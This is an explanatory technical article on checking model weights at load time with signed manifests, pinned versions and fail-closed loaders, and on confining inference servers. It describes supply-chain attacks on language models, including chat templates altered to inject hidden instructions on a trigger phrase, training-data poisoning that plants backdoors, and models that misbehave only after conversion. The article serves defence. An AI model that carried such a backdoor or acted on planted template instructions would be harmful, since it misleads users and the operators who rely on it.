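# Verifying Model Weights at Load Time and Confining the Server That Runs Them

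## How model files are loaded, and what can go wrong

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained machine-learning model. An inference server is a program that reads these numbers from storage, puts them into the memory of a graphics processor (GPU) and uses them to answer requests. Many organisations serve open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the people who run the server often did not make the files it loads. The files came from a public website, perhaps through a third party who compressed them, and may have sat in a company storage account for months before the server opened them. Several people could have changed them along the way. Operators can check the files before loading them, and can restrict what the server can reach in case the check misses something.

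### What a server loads

Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows how much there is to check. A copy on Hugging Face, the largest public hub for models, takes up 1.56 terabytes in 118 files. Ninety-six of those are weight files, most of them around 17 gigabytes. The others are far smaller and include a 7-kilobyte configuration file called config.json, a licence, and several Python scripts that prepare text and images for the model. Together, these files make up the model artifact, which is everything a server loads to run the model. Most artifacts also include a tokenizer, which cuts text into the numbered units the model works on, and a chat template, which lays out a conversation in the format the model saw in training. Some files in a model repository are inert data and some are executable, as *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026) notes, and a file's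 size doesn't show which kind it is.

The small files in a model's repository determine what the server does with the large ones. vLLM, a widely used open-source inference server, opens config.json first, according to vLLM's *Integration with Hugging Face*. The model_type field determines how the server interprets the rest of the configuration. If neither vLLM nor Hugging Face's own library recognises the type, another field can point to a Python module in the model's repository, which the library imports. Importing a module runs it, so vLLM allows this only if the operator has turned on the trust_remote_code option. A further field selects the code that builds the model. vLLM then loads the tokenizer and the weights. It looks for weights in safetensors, a format that holds only data, and if it finds none, it falls back to an older PyTorch format that can carry code.

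So someone who can edit 7 kilobytes of configuration can influence which code runs and which files the loader opens. *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain* (2025) describes other keys in Hugging Face configuration files that name files to read or write, and one that can send the loader to a different repository.

A chat template is a program too. Most are written in Jinja2, a templating language with conditions and loops, and the server runs the template on every request. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added fewer than ten lines to existing templates, which then inserted a hidden instruction at the start of the prompt whenever the user's message contained a trigger phrase. The models gave wrong answers when the phrase appeared and behaved normally otherwise, although no weights had been changed. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain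 Applications* (2026) describes a similar attack through an altered wrapper script and its metadata.

These files can also cause problems without an attacker. Kimi K3 was released without a chat template. A contributor explained in a Hugging Face post that its prompt format is in one of the Python scripts, which a server can use only if the operator allows repository code to run. Software that does not run the script needed a substitute, and a downstream project published one within hours of the release. The contributor compared the substitute with the original script and found that they differed on every conversation that declared tools (outside functions the model may call). An operator who had checked all 96 weight files and used that template would still have sent the model slightly misformatted prompts.

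### From the publisher to the GPU

Until a publisher releases a model, only its staff and anyone who has broken into its systems can alter the model. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025), which proposes a way to check models on the GPU, cites an intern who sabotaged internal models at ByteDance. The publisher may also have started from someone else's model. Google, announcing a library for signing models, describes three stages: one team trains a large foundation model, another fine-tunes it for a task, and a third builds it into an application. Different companies often handle these stages, and the model passes through a hub between stages.

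Anyone who controls the publisher's account or compromises the hub can change the files there. A model on Hugging Face is a Git repository, which is a folder with a recorded history of versions. A program that requests the model by name alone gets the latest version.

Many users never load the publisher's own files. Publishers typically release weights at full precision, and volunteers convert them into smaller, lower-precision versions. Fogel and colleagues report that by April 2026 Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million files in GGUF, the dominant format for these versions, which stores the weights and template in a single file. Whoever did the conversion could have changed anything in that file. Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms also offer models from Hugging Face, so a customer can receive a bad model without visiting the hub.

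A cautious operator copies an approved version into the company's own storage. This removes the dependence on the hub, but anyone with write access to the storage can alter the model, including an outsider with stolen credentials. An attacker who can intercept the connection used to transfer the files could also alter them.

The last stage of loading happens on the machine that runs the server, usually inside a container. A container is one or more programs to which the operating system gives a separate view of files, network and other processes. An inference server in one container can access its own Python libraries and its folder of weights, but not the files of a database in another container. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) describes how weights reach such a container in KServe, a model-serving platform built on Kubernetes, the standard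 system for running containers across many machines. The container's image does not include the weights, so before each new copy of the server starts, a helper container downloads them to a volume (storage that several containers can share) and exits.

The server reaches the volume through a mount, which attaches a file system at a path such as /models. If the mount is read-only, the server gets an error when it tries to write there. Another container with a writable mount of the same volume can still change the files, and so can an administrator who is allowed to run commands in such a container. KServe mounts the model read-only in the server's container, but Kliukovkin points out that this leaves a check-to-use gap, because the helper would check the files only once and they then sit on a shared volume. If the server's container alone crashes and restarts, the helper does not run again,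 and the server reads the same files without a new check.

Finally, the loader copies the weights into GPU memory. They usually pass through the computer's main memory, where software on the central processor can inspect them. NVIDIA's GPUDirect Storage moves them straight from disk to GPU. A check on the processor then has to read the files separately, which takes extra time and again allows the files to change between the check and the load.

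A check can detect only changes made before it runs, so verifying Kimi K3 when it is downloaded from the hub won't catch a later change in the company's storage. For this reason, Gan and Ghodsi ideally want a check before every use.

### Four failures

Model files can be corrupted without an attacker if a download stops halfway or a disk returns a wrong bit. A truncated file will usually make the loader fail with an error, but a flipped bit inside a weight file often will not, because almost any pattern of bits is a valid number. In Kliukovkin's tests, for example, the system kept killing the 140-gigabyte download for exceeding its memory limit until Kliukovkin raised the limit fourfold. Kliukovkin lists corruption among the things a check at download would catch, but doesn't say how often it happens.

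In a substitution, the server gets an intact file that is not the intended one. It may be a different model, or the same model with some files or numbers changed. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found an easy way to do this. When a publisher deletes its Hugging Face account, the name becomes available again. An attacker can register it, upload a model under the old title, and supply that model to every program that still requests the old one. If the publisher moved the model to a new account first, Hugging Face redirects old requests there until the attacker registers the old name. Users notice neither the redirect nor its failure. Unit 42 took over abandoned names that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry still listed, and got a remote shell on both platforms. Google has since begun daily scans for orphaned models. Unit 42 advises developers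 to request one specific commit, a fixed point in the repository's history, and to keep internal copies of sensitive models.

A model file can also compromise the program that opens it. Some formats let a model carry code by design, and other files exploit a bug in the loader. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2025) describes six previously unknown flaws in loading features that their makers promote as secure. Each flaw let a crafted model run arbitrary code. Such code starts with all the server's permissions, so it can read users' prompts, for instance, or the hub access token, which vLLM takes from an environment variable.

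Weights can also load correctly and then behave badly. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), joint guidance from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and agencies of seven other countries, lists models that someone has degraded overall, models biased on particular topics, and models with a backdoor, which perform normally until a hidden trigger changes their behaviour. A loader finds nothing wrong in the file's contents, because a poisoned weight is a number like any other.

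One attack can involve more than one of these. Unit 42 demonstrated a substitution whose payload was code. A poisoned chat template doesn't change the weights but counts as bad behaviour, and it is also a substitution if a redistributor added it.

### Verification and confinement

Verification uses a hash to check whether a file is the intended one. A hash is a short value that a program computes from a file, and in practice no two different files share the same one. For example, Hugging Face displays a 64-character hash beginning 8a03dada beside one 4.48-megabyte file of the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The hash of a 17-gigabyte file would also have 64 characters, and changing a single byte of either file would produce a completely different hash.

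A hash helps only if the expected value comes from somewhere the attacker cannot change. An intruder who can replace a weight file in a storage account can also replace a list of hashes stored next to it. A digital signature solves this problem because the publisher computes it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If Moonshot AI signed a list of hashes for all of Kimi K3's files, an intruder could compute new hashes for altered files but could not sign the new list with Moonshot's key. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is an open specification for such signed lists.

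New Zealand's NCSC warns that hashes and signatures verify a file only against its source and do not reveal changes made before publication. In arguing for signing, Google similarly assumes that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. A publisher can unknowingly sign a backdoored model, and the signature will still be valid.

Confinement limits the damage if the file or the loader is bad. The protection an ordinary container gives depends on the host kernel, the core of the operating system, which all such containers on a machine share. A program needs the kernel for nearly everything outside its own memory, and each request it makes is a system call. To read a weight file, for example, the loader makes one call to open it and more to read it. Malicious code inside the server can make system calls too, and if one triggers a kernel bug, the code may escape its container and reach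 everything else on the machine. Hardened runtimes such as gVisor, Firecracker and Kata Containers add a barrier between the server and the host kernel.

The server's permissions matter as much as the barrier around it. On Vertex AI, Unit 42's shell ran in a dedicated container with limited scope. On Azure, it inherited the permissions of the endpoint that served the model, which Unit 42 describes as an initial access point into the customer's cloud environment. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, argue for checking an artifact's origin before admitting it and also restricting the server's network access, file access and privileges, because integrity checks alone cannot rule out a backdoor.

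| Failure | Verification | Confinement |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental corruption | Detects it | Does not help |
| Substitution | Detects it, given a trustworthy hash or signature | Limits the damage if the substitute carries code |
| A file that runs code or exploits the loader | Detects it only if someone added the attack after signing | Limits what the code can reach |
| Weights that load correctly but behave badly | Detects them only if someone altered them after signing | Does little, since the answers still go out to users |

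The bottom right cell is the weak spot, because a server has to send out its answers and no sandbox can filter out the bad ones.

### Kinds of evidence

Much of the case for these defences rests on reasoning about their design. Kliukovkin, in a threat model, and Tan and colleagues, in a position paper, work out what a check or a barrier would achieve if its assumptions held. Benchmarks measure how much time the protection adds. Vulnerability research, like that of Digregorio and colleagues, proves that an attack works against a particular version of a piece of software, but not that anyone has used the attack.

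Scans of model hubs have much broader coverage, but they count only what the scanner recognises. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) started with 16,977 models that one scanning service had flagged and found 3,757 of them in public code on GitHub. They then looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 Python files that used flagged models, and none of the patterns included a check of where the model came from. The code comes from open-source projects, and probably few of them are production servers. Interviews with practitioners and incident reports are better sources on what companies do in production.

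## What a signed manifest proves and what it leaves open

A manifest is a single list with the hash of every file in a model. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) gives two reasons for signing a manifest. If the publisher signed each file separately, an attacker could combine validly signed files from different releases into a model that the publisher never put together. If the publisher signed the whole model as one block, anyone who needed only a few of the files would have to download and check all of them.

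The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, introduced OMS, its specification for signed manifests, in June 2025. According to *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025), it supports models of any format and size. The Sigstore project maintains model-signing, a free library and command-line tool that creates and checks OMS signatures.

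### What the signature file contains

The tool writes the signature to a separate file, model.sig by default, and leaves the model's files unchanged. The signature file has three nested layers.

The innermost layer is a statement in the format of in-toto, a framework for signed claims about software. According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a statement has a version identifier, a list of subjects (the things the claim is about, each with a name and a hash), a predicate type, and a predicate, which holds the claim. In OMS, the statement contains the path and hash of every file in the model. Sigstore's descriptions of the same release differ on where these paths and hashes go. The README, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), puts them among the subjects, while the programming guide, *model_signing*, puts them in the predicate.

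The position of the hashes in the statement matters if other software reads it. A general in-toto tool may take one file and look for its hash among the subjects. Maruseac (2024) warned in *Add in-toto format with hashes of files as subjects* that such a tool can miss problems because it doesn't check that all the hashes are present. If config.json were missing, for example, each remaining file would still pass, so a verifier for models has to compare the complete list.

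The next layer is an envelope in the DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope) format, which holds the statement and its signature. The outermost layer is a Sigstore bundle, which adds the other material a verifier needs to check the signature. For ordinary keys, this is a public key or a chain of certificates. For Sigstore's own signing method, it is a short-lived certificate and the details of an entry in a public log. The bundle has the same structure in every case, so an organisation can change how it manages keys without changing the file format.

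### How signing and verification work

Signing takes five steps:

1. The publisher puts the finished files in one folder. The tool skips Git's own files by default, and the publisher can exclude others.
2. The tool hashes every file. It can also cut large files into pieces and hash those in parallel.
3. The tool writes the paths and hashes in a standard form and puts them in the statement.
4. The tool signs the statement with a private key.
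5. The tool saves the bundle as model.sig, which the publisher distributes with the model.

Verification takes four:

1. The operator tells the tool which signer to expect.
2. The tool checks that the signature is valid and comes from that signer.
3. The tool hashes the files on disk again.
4. The tool compares the new paths and hashes with the signed list and reports success only if they match.

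Red Hat demonstrates this on a small model from IBM's Granite family. Verification succeeded on the signed model, then failed with the message "Signature mismatch" after someone deleted config.json. The message is a little misleading, because the signature was still valid but the folder no longer matched the list. Later versions of the tool explain the cause in more detail.

The timing of signing and verification affects which alterations they catch. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends signing a model as early as possible, since an insider could alter it between the end of training and publication. It also recommends verifying the model right after download and, ideally, again just before loading it into memory. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends checking the model each time someone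 uses it.

### Keys, certificates and logins

The simplest way to sign is with a key pair that the publisher generates and keeps. The operator needs the public key from a reliable source and has to trust that only the publisher holds the private key. The tool also works with hardware devices that store the private key and make it harder to copy. A thief who gets the key can sign any model as the publisher. The bundle has no independent record of signing times, so the operator can't tell the publisher's old signatures from the thief's new ones. The publisher then has to replace the key and sign its models again.

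A certificate authority signs a certificate stating that a public key belongs to a particular holder. If the operator trusts the authority's root certificate, the publisher can switch to a new key without sending it to every operator. But the operator then depends on the authority as well as the publisher. A publisher can also sign its own certificate, but then no outside party has confirmed the publisher's identity, and many organisations prohibit self-signed certificates.

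NVIDIA has used OMS since March 2025 to sign every model it publishes in NGC, its model catalogue. *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains that NVIDIA signs each version just before publication, which is later than the Coalition for Secure AI would like unless the model was also signed at the end of training. Users download the model and its signature, fetch NVIDIA's certificate from an NVIDIA server, and run the tool. An intruder who controlled both the catalogue and that server could supply a bad model with a matching signature and certificate. An operator can avoid most of this risk by getting the certificate once, confirming it through another channel and keeping a copy.

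NVIDIA's examples of signed models include Llama 3.1, which Meta made. A user who verifies the model against NVIDIA's certificate learns that NVIDIA published this copy, but not whether it matches what Meta released.

Sigstore's own method needs no long-lived key. The publisher logs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft, or an automated build system presents its own identity. The signing tool creates a new key pair and sends the public key and proof of the login to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the login with the provider, issues a certificate that ties the key to the account, and records the certificate in a public log. After signing, the tool uploads the signature and certificate to a second public log, Rekor, which returns a signed timestamp.

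The certificate soon expires, but the timestamp lets a verifier confirm that the signature was made while the certificate was valid, so the model can still be verified years later. The publisher has no permanent key to lose, but the operator has to trust the login provider, Fulcio and the logs.

The next table shows what an attacker gains from each kind of theft or break-in. The rows on Sigstore draw on its *Threat Model*, which covers the compromise of each component.

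| What the attacker controls | What the attacker can do | How to recover |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher's private key | Sign any model as the publisher | Replace the key and sign the models again |
| An ordinary certificate authority | Certify a false key for any publisher that operators trust the authority to name | Stop trusting the authority |
| The publisher's login account | Sign any model that operators trust this account to sign | Stop accepting the account until its owner has it back |
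| The login provider | Sign as any of the provider's users | Stop accepting the provider |
| Fulcio | Sign as anyone, from any provider | Sigstore revokes Fulcio's key |
| Rekor | Make a signature from an expired certificate look valid, or hide valid signatures | Sigstore replaces the log's key; repairing the log itself is hard |
| Sigstore's root keys | Impersonate Fulcio and the logs, and so sign as anyone | Sigstore's administrators can't recover without regaining control of the root |

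Sigstore keeps its root keys offline and spreads them across several organisations, so a thief would have to steal more than one key. A publisher's login account is much easier to steal. Sigstore recommends two-factor authentication for every account that signs, but its login protocol provides no way to check whether an account has it enabled.

On 19 May 2026, 633 malicious versions of packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software, passed Sigstore verification because the attacker had obtained valid certificates through a maintainer's compromised account (VentureBeat, 2026). Less than two weeks later, an attacker used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to publish malicious versions of at least 32 packages. Unit 42 points out that their provenance records were accurate, because Red Hat's build system had built the packages with the malware in them. Both attacks involved software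 packages rather than models, but a model publisher that signs with Sigstore relies on the same kind of login.

The public logs help after a theft. Verifiers reject signatures that aren't in the logs, so the publisher can look up everything the stolen account signed and when. Sigstore's *Don’t Panic*, a guide to handling compromised accounts, has the operator first remove the account from the list of allowed signers. The operator can restore the account once its owner has regained control, whereas a stolen long-lived key could never be restored.

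The logs don't prevent misuse, though. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announced version 1.0 of the tool, presents the log as a safeguard against insiders who pass off their own models as the company's. An insider with access to the account can still do this, and the company will find out only if someone is watching the log. Sigstore's monitoring program can follow identities in only one type of log entry, so a publisher should check that its model signatures produce that type.

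### The guarantee, stated precisely

Suppose the signer's list pairs each path *p* with *H(f)*, the hash of the file *f* at that path. An operator later verifies a folder that has a file *g* at the same path, and verification succeeds. The operator can conclude that *g* and *f* are identical, for every file on the list, if four conditions hold:

- The hash function is collision-resistant, which means that nobody can find two different files with the same hash.
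- The signature scheme is unforgeable, which means that nobody can sign a new list without the private key.
- The verifier is intact and does what its makers intended.
- The operator chose the expected signer in advance, from a source the attacker doesn't control.

An intact verifier accepts a list only if it has a valid signature from the expected signer. Since nobody can forge the signature, the signer's key must have signed this exact list. The verifier also found that *H(g)* equals *H(f)*. If *g* and *f* were different files, they would be a collision, which the first condition rules out, so they must be the same file.

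The hash and signature conditions are the safest of the four. Standard choices such as SHA-256 for hashing and elliptic-curve keys for signing have no known practical break. The verifier is more likely to go wrong. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, when verification failed, version 1.0 of the command-line tool also printed that verification had passed and exited with the success code. A start-up script that relied on that code would have loaded a tampered model. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug. The verifier is also a download that an attacker could replace, so NVIDIA advises users to check the package's hash when they install it.

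A valid Sigstore signature identifies the signer only as someone who logged in to a particular account at a particular time, provided that the login provider and Sigstore's services worked correctly. It doesn't show that this person was entitled to use the account or authorized to sign that model.

The guarantee covers only the files listed in the manifest, as they were when the verifier read them. A publisher can leave files out when signing. An example in the programming guide leaves out README.md, which is harmless, but leaving out a chat template would let anyone change it without breaking the signature. Since version 1.1.0, the tool records which files the publisher excluded and ignores them automatically during verification. An operator should read the exclusions before relying on the result.

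### A model with six files

Suppose a publisher, Alder, releases version 2 of a model as six files: four weight shards, a config.json and a chat template. Alder signs all six through Sigstore. An operator copies the model and its signature file, model.sig, to company storage and sets the company's servers to verify the folder, with Alder's release account as the expected signer. An attacker then gets write access to the storage, but not to the servers or Alder's account.

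If an attacker changes one byte in a shard, its hash no longer matches the one in the manifest, and verification fails. A disk error that changed the same byte would have the same result. The attacker can't get around the check by updating the hash in model.sig, because that invalidates the signature. Swapping the names of two shards also fails, because the manifest ties each hash to a path.

Next, the attacker leaves the six files alone and adds a Python script to the folder. By default, verification fails again because the script isn't in the manifest. But version 1.1.0 added an option, `--ignore_unsigned_files`, that makes the tool ignore any file that isn't in the manifest. With this option on, verification succeeds even though the attacker's script is still in the folder.

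The option is convenient because other software may leave harmless files in the folder, such as a download cache. But loaders find some files by name or extension, and the extra script would be sure to do nothing only if the loader opened just the files on the signed list. vLLM, for example, looks for safetensors files, so an extra one could affect what it loads. An operator who would otherwise need the option can copy the listed files to an empty folder, verify that folder without the option, and load the model from there.

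The attacker now puts malicious code in the folder, makes a new list of all seven files, and signs the list with their own GitHub account. Every hash matches, and Sigstore confirms that the signature is valid. Verification fails only because the operator had specified Alder's account.

This is why the tool has no default signer. The operator must name one and get that name from somewhere other than the model's folder. If a script read the expected account from a text file next to the weights, the attacker could edit that file too.

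For its Granite models, IBM tells users to expect a signature tied to one IBM email address and IBM's own login service. Checking both matters because a careless or malicious login service could confirm a login under someone else's address. IBM still calls its model signing experimental. It warns users to make sure no files have been added, removed or modified before they run the check, because ordinary local edits would also make it fail.

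An organisation that uses models from many publishers needs a policy that says which account may sign which model. If the policy accepted any model from any approved publisher, the attacker could replace Alder's model with a weaker one from another approved publisher, and verification would succeed. Sigstore's threat model suggests further points for the policy, including which login providers to accept, how well they handle stolen accounts, and how to withdraw approval from a signer.

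### Old versions with valid signatures

The attacker still has one option, a rollback attack, which requires no forgery. Suppose version 1 of Alder's model had a faulty chat template, which Alder fixed in version 2. The attacker puts version 1 back in storage, along with its original model.sig. The hashes match, the signature is valid, and Alder is the expected signer, so verification succeeds and the server loads the faulty version.

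The signature can't prevent this, because Alder did sign version 1. The log's timestamp shows when Alder signed it, but not whether Alder has released anything since.

The simplest defence is to pin a version. The operator records which release it has approved and rejects everything else. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that a publisher can compute a root hash, a single value that identifies the whole collection of files. The operator could pin that hash. Version 1 would then fail because its root hash is different. Alder's other models would also fail, although they would pass a check of the signer alone. Someone has to update the pin with each release, and it must be stored where the attacker can't change it, such as in the server's configuration.

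Once the operator has pinned a root hash, the signature matters mainly when they approve a new release. After that, a match with the pinned hash is enough to show that the files haven't changed.

The operator could also keep a blocklist of bad versions. Sigstore recommends this for container images, because an image with a known fault still has a valid signature and an attacker could trick someone into running it again. A blocklist covers only the versions that the operator already knows are bad.

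In The Update Framework (TUF), a system for distributing software updates securely, the publisher regularly signs a short statement of which version is current, with a version number and an expiry date. A client rejects a statement that has expired or has a lower number than one it has already seen. An attacker can fool a new client with an old statement only until that statement expires.

Sigstore uses TUF to distribute its own keys, so a user who receives outdated keys can detect the problem. This protection doesn't cover the models people sign with Sigstore, so Alder would have to set up TUF for its models separately. Sigstore's *Frequently asked questions* notes that TUF typically requires developers to manage keys themselves. If Alder's statement expired before Alder renewed it, the operator's servers might refuse to load a good model.

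An operator that approves each version by hand can pin that version and get the same protection as expiring metadata with less work. Expiring metadata is more useful for servers that automatically switch to a publisher's latest release, because nobody chooses a version to pin.

### Why signing doesn't test behaviour

Now suppose no attacker has reached the operator's storage, but months earlier someone planted poisoned pages on websites from which Alder collected its training data. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) cites a 2025 finding that about 250 poisoned documents are enough to compromise a language model of any size. "Any size" goes further than the experiments, in which the largest model had 13 billion parameters. The backdoor also only made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Still, 250 documents is a tiny part of a large model's training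 data, and an outsider could plausibly publish that many.

If this happened to Alder, it would sign a backdoored model without knowing it, and every operator's check would succeed. Signing earlier wouldn't help, since nobody altered a file at any point.

People who promote signing generally accept that it has limits. The Coalition for Secure AI writes that signing doesn't guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, which depend on the training process and data. It says publishers can also sign claims other than integrity, which is the claim that a model has a certain hash. A provenance claim is that a certain process produced the model from certain inputs. A publisher or tester can also claim that the model has some property, such as a benchmark score.

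A signature shows who made a claim, not whether the claim is true. A tester may honestly report that a backdoored model passed every test if none of them contained the trigger phrase. Signed claims are probably most useful after something has gone wrong. If Alder learns that one of its datasets was poisoned, provenance records can show which models it trained on that data. If a tester's claim turns out to be false, operators know to doubt that tester's other claims.

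Scanners examine the files themselves, for example to find code in formats that allow it. Tan and colleagues propose a gate that combines several of these checks before an organisation admits a model. The gate enforces rules about file formats, verifies any signatures and provenance records, and runs scans. It then allows, blocks or quarantines the model. In their example, a team downloads a model that has no identified signer and comes in a format that can run code when it loads. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing, and a person then decides what to do. Tan and colleagues have planned an evaluation of the gate but haven't reported results. They expect scans to miss subtle backdoors, and suggest that an organisation may have to test models on its own tasks.

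Whether all these records should go in one signature is still unsettled. The model-signing README describes plans to store information about the model in the OMS statement, and the Coalition for Secure AI sees this flexibility as an advantage of the format. In the project's discussion forum, ralphbean argues for separate, individually signed records in *OMS model signature and other attestations*. People often scan a model after its release, sometimes repeatedly. If the publisher's signature covered a file of scan results, adding a new result would change the file and break the signature on the whole model.

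If records are separate, someone could delete one without breaking the model's signature. ralphbean answers that operators can require certain records from certain signers and reject a model that lacks them, but this protects only operators who have written such a policy. Separate records still seem better, since publishers, scanners and testers work at different times and often for different organisations.

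When a volunteer converts Alder's model to a smaller, lower-precision format, the new files have different hashes, so Alder's signature no longer applies to them. The Coalition for Secure AI says that whoever makes a derived model should sign it, and can pass on claims about the original that they have checked. Those claims may not hold for the new version. Sharif describes an attack in which a model behaves normally at full precision and badly after conversion. Even if Alder's test results for the original are accurate, an operator who loads the converted model would still need to test it.

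## Halting the load when a check fails

A signature check protects a server only if a failure stops the load. If a start-up script found an altered shard in Alder's model, logged a warning and loaded the files anyway, the attacker's version would still end up on the GPU.

In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published eight principles for designing secure systems. Massacci, in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*, reprints them and disputes how people apply one of them, fail-safe defaults. Under this principle, a system refuses access unless there is a positive reason to grant it. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that a bug in such a system tends to shut out someone who should have access, which people soon notice, while a bug in a system that allows access unless a rule forbids it tends to let the wrong person in, which might go unnoticed.

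A loader that follows the principle fails closed, meaning it loads a model only after every check has succeeded. A loader that instead loads unless a check finds a problem would also reject a shard with the wrong hash. But if the verifier ran out of memory halfway through the weights without finding a problem, this second loader would load the half-checked model.

The principle makes silent failures less likely but doesn't rule them out. Version 1.0 of the model-signing tool had a bug that made it report success after a failed check, so even a correctly designed loader that relied on it would have loaded the model. Sigstore had introduced a fix in an earlier test release, 0.3.0, to make verification stop when a model failed. An operator can catch faults like these by deliberately damaging a copy of a model and confirming that the server doesn't load it.

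### A loader that verifies first

The pseudocode below blocks the load by default. The server's configuration supplies the policy, which contains the expected signer and the root hash of the approved release.

```
load_model(source, policy):
    approved = false

    try, with a time limit:
        folder       = private copy of source
        manifest     = read_signed_list(folder/model.sig, policy.signer)
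        same_release = root_hash(manifest) equals policy.root_hash
        same_files   = paths in folder, except model.sig,
                       equal paths in manifest
        same_hashes  = each file's hash equals its hash in manifest
        approved     = same_release and same_files and same_hashes
    on any error or time-out:
        approved = false

    if not approved:
        record the reason, alert someone, exit with an error

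    read config.json, tokenizer, chat template and weights from folder
```

The function `read_signed_list` raises an error if the signature is missing, invalid or from another signer. Any error in the block, including one the programmer didn't foresee, leads to a refusal.

The verifier has to check the files before the loader reads config.json, because that file can cause the server to import Python code from the model's folder. If the check ran afterwards, malicious code could already be running and interfere with it. The verifier has to read model.sig before it can establish whether that file is trustworthy, so it should treat model.sig as possibly malicious too. The private copy stops other programs from changing the files between the check and the load, though copying a model as large as Kimi K3 takes a lot of time and disk space.

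| Outcome | Possible causes | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Everything matches | The files are the approved release | Load the model |
| Wrong hash | A disk or download error, or tampering | Refuse; keep the bad copy for investigation, then fetch and check a new one |
| Missing file | An interrupted download, or a deletion | Refuse; fetch a complete copy and check it |
| Extra file | A leftover cache, or an attacker's script | Refuse; copy only the listed files to an empty folder and check that |
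| Missing signature | The publisher doesn't sign, or someone deleted model.sig | Refuse until a person has reviewed the model and signed it with the company's own key |
| Unknown signer | The publisher changed accounts, or an attacker signed the files | Refuse; confirm any new signer through another channel |
| Verifier crash | A bug, too little memory, or a file made to crash it | Refuse; retry a few times, then alert someone |
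| Log unreachable | A network fault or an outage at Sigstore | Check the log record stored in the bundle; refuse if it is missing or invalid |

A hash mismatch is a definite failure, and checking the same files again will normally give the same result. Retrying makes sense if the verifier crashes, because the check hasn't produced a result. But if the loader loaded the model anyway after three crashes, an attacker could bypass the check with a file that crashes the verifier every time.

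A lax policy is most likely to fail when a signature is missing. Many organisations will want to run some unsigned models, and the easy way to allow this is to skip the check when there is no model.sig. An attacker could then get an altered copy of Alder's model past the loader by deleting its signature. If the company signs the unsigned models it has approved, the loader can require a signature for every model.

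### The Model Validation Operator

The model-signing tool leaves enforcement to its users. In June 2025 Sigstore announced a program that enforces the result in Kubernetes, the Model Validation Operator. ("Operator" is Kubernetes' word for a program that automates a task in a cluster. "Validator" will do here, to keep the program apart from the people who run the server.) Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes how it works:

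1. An administrator creates a ModelValidation record, which gives the paths of the model and its signature and the signer to expect.
2. An engineer adds a validation label to the inference server's pod. A pod is a group of containers that Kubernetes starts together.
3. When someone creates the pod, Kubernetes sends the request to the validator's webhook, a service that Kubernetes calls before it accepts certain requests.
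4. If the webhook finds the label, it adds an init container to the pod. Kubernetes runs init containers first, and they must finish successfully before the main containers start.
5. The init container runs the model-signing tool. If verification succeeds, the inference server starts. If it fails, the init container exits with an error and the server doesn't start.

The webhook itself couldn't check a large model in time. It has 10 seconds to respond by default and 30 at most, according to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*. Hashing the 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3 in 30 seconds would require reading 52 gigabytes a second. The webhook therefore only edits the pod's definition, and the init container, which can take much longer, checks the files.

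Sigstore eventually wants clusters to reject bad models before accepting the pod. It is exploring a way to package models like container images, so that the webhook could verify a signed manifest without downloading the weights. That would be fast, but something would still have to compare the weights with the manifest after the download.

The ModelValidation record is stored in Kubernetes, so an attacker who can write only to the model's storage can't change the expected signer, but anyone with permission to edit the record can. The version that Sigstore announced allowed one record per namespace (a named division of a cluster), so a company with models from several signers would have needed several namespaces.

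Sigstore described that version as an early proof of concept and alpha software. Red Hat now ships the validator for OpenShift, its version of Kubernetes, as part of Trusted Artifact Signer. The validator was still a "Tech Preview" in August 2026, according to Red Hat's security advisory *RHSA 2026:50911* (2026). In *Technology previews*, Red Hat warns that such features may be incomplete and recommends against using them in production. The validator is therefore a working example of the design, but there is little record so far of how it handles outages and large fleets.

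### Where the validator can fail open

If a pod has no validation label, the webhook skips it and the server loads its model without a check. An engineer could forget the label, and adding it later has no effect until someone recreates the pod. This opt-in design is the reverse of a fail-safe default.

Sigstore's *Kubernetes Policy Controller* describes a related tool with a similar default. The tool checks only the namespaces that opt in, unless an administrator makes it check every namespace that hasn't opted out. With the validator, an administrator could add a rule that rejects any unlabelled pod in the namespaces used for inference. Kubernetes can enforce simple rules like this without calling a webhook.

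The validator also depends on Kubernetes being able to reach its webhook. If a call to a webhook fails or times out, Kubernetes rejects the request under the default failure policy, Fail. If the policy is Ignore, Kubernetes accepts the request without the webhook's change. With that setting, if the validator's webhook were down, Kubernetes would create the pod without the init container, and the inference server would start without the check.

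Published advice on this setting conflicts. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* recommends Ignore for webhooks that modify requests, with a second check to inspect the final result. *Fail Open Mitigation*, from the policy software company Styra, also recommends failing open for webhooks that apply to all resources, and using Styra's monitoring product to find whatever got through. NVIDIA recommends Fail "in every environment" for Dynamo, its system for serving models, and allows Ignore only as a brief emergency measure.

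Some of this disagreement arises because the webhooks do different things. Dynamo's webhooks fill in default settings and check configurations, and NVIDIA wants to keep invalid configurations out of the cluster. Styra discusses webhooks that can block every change to a cluster when they go down.

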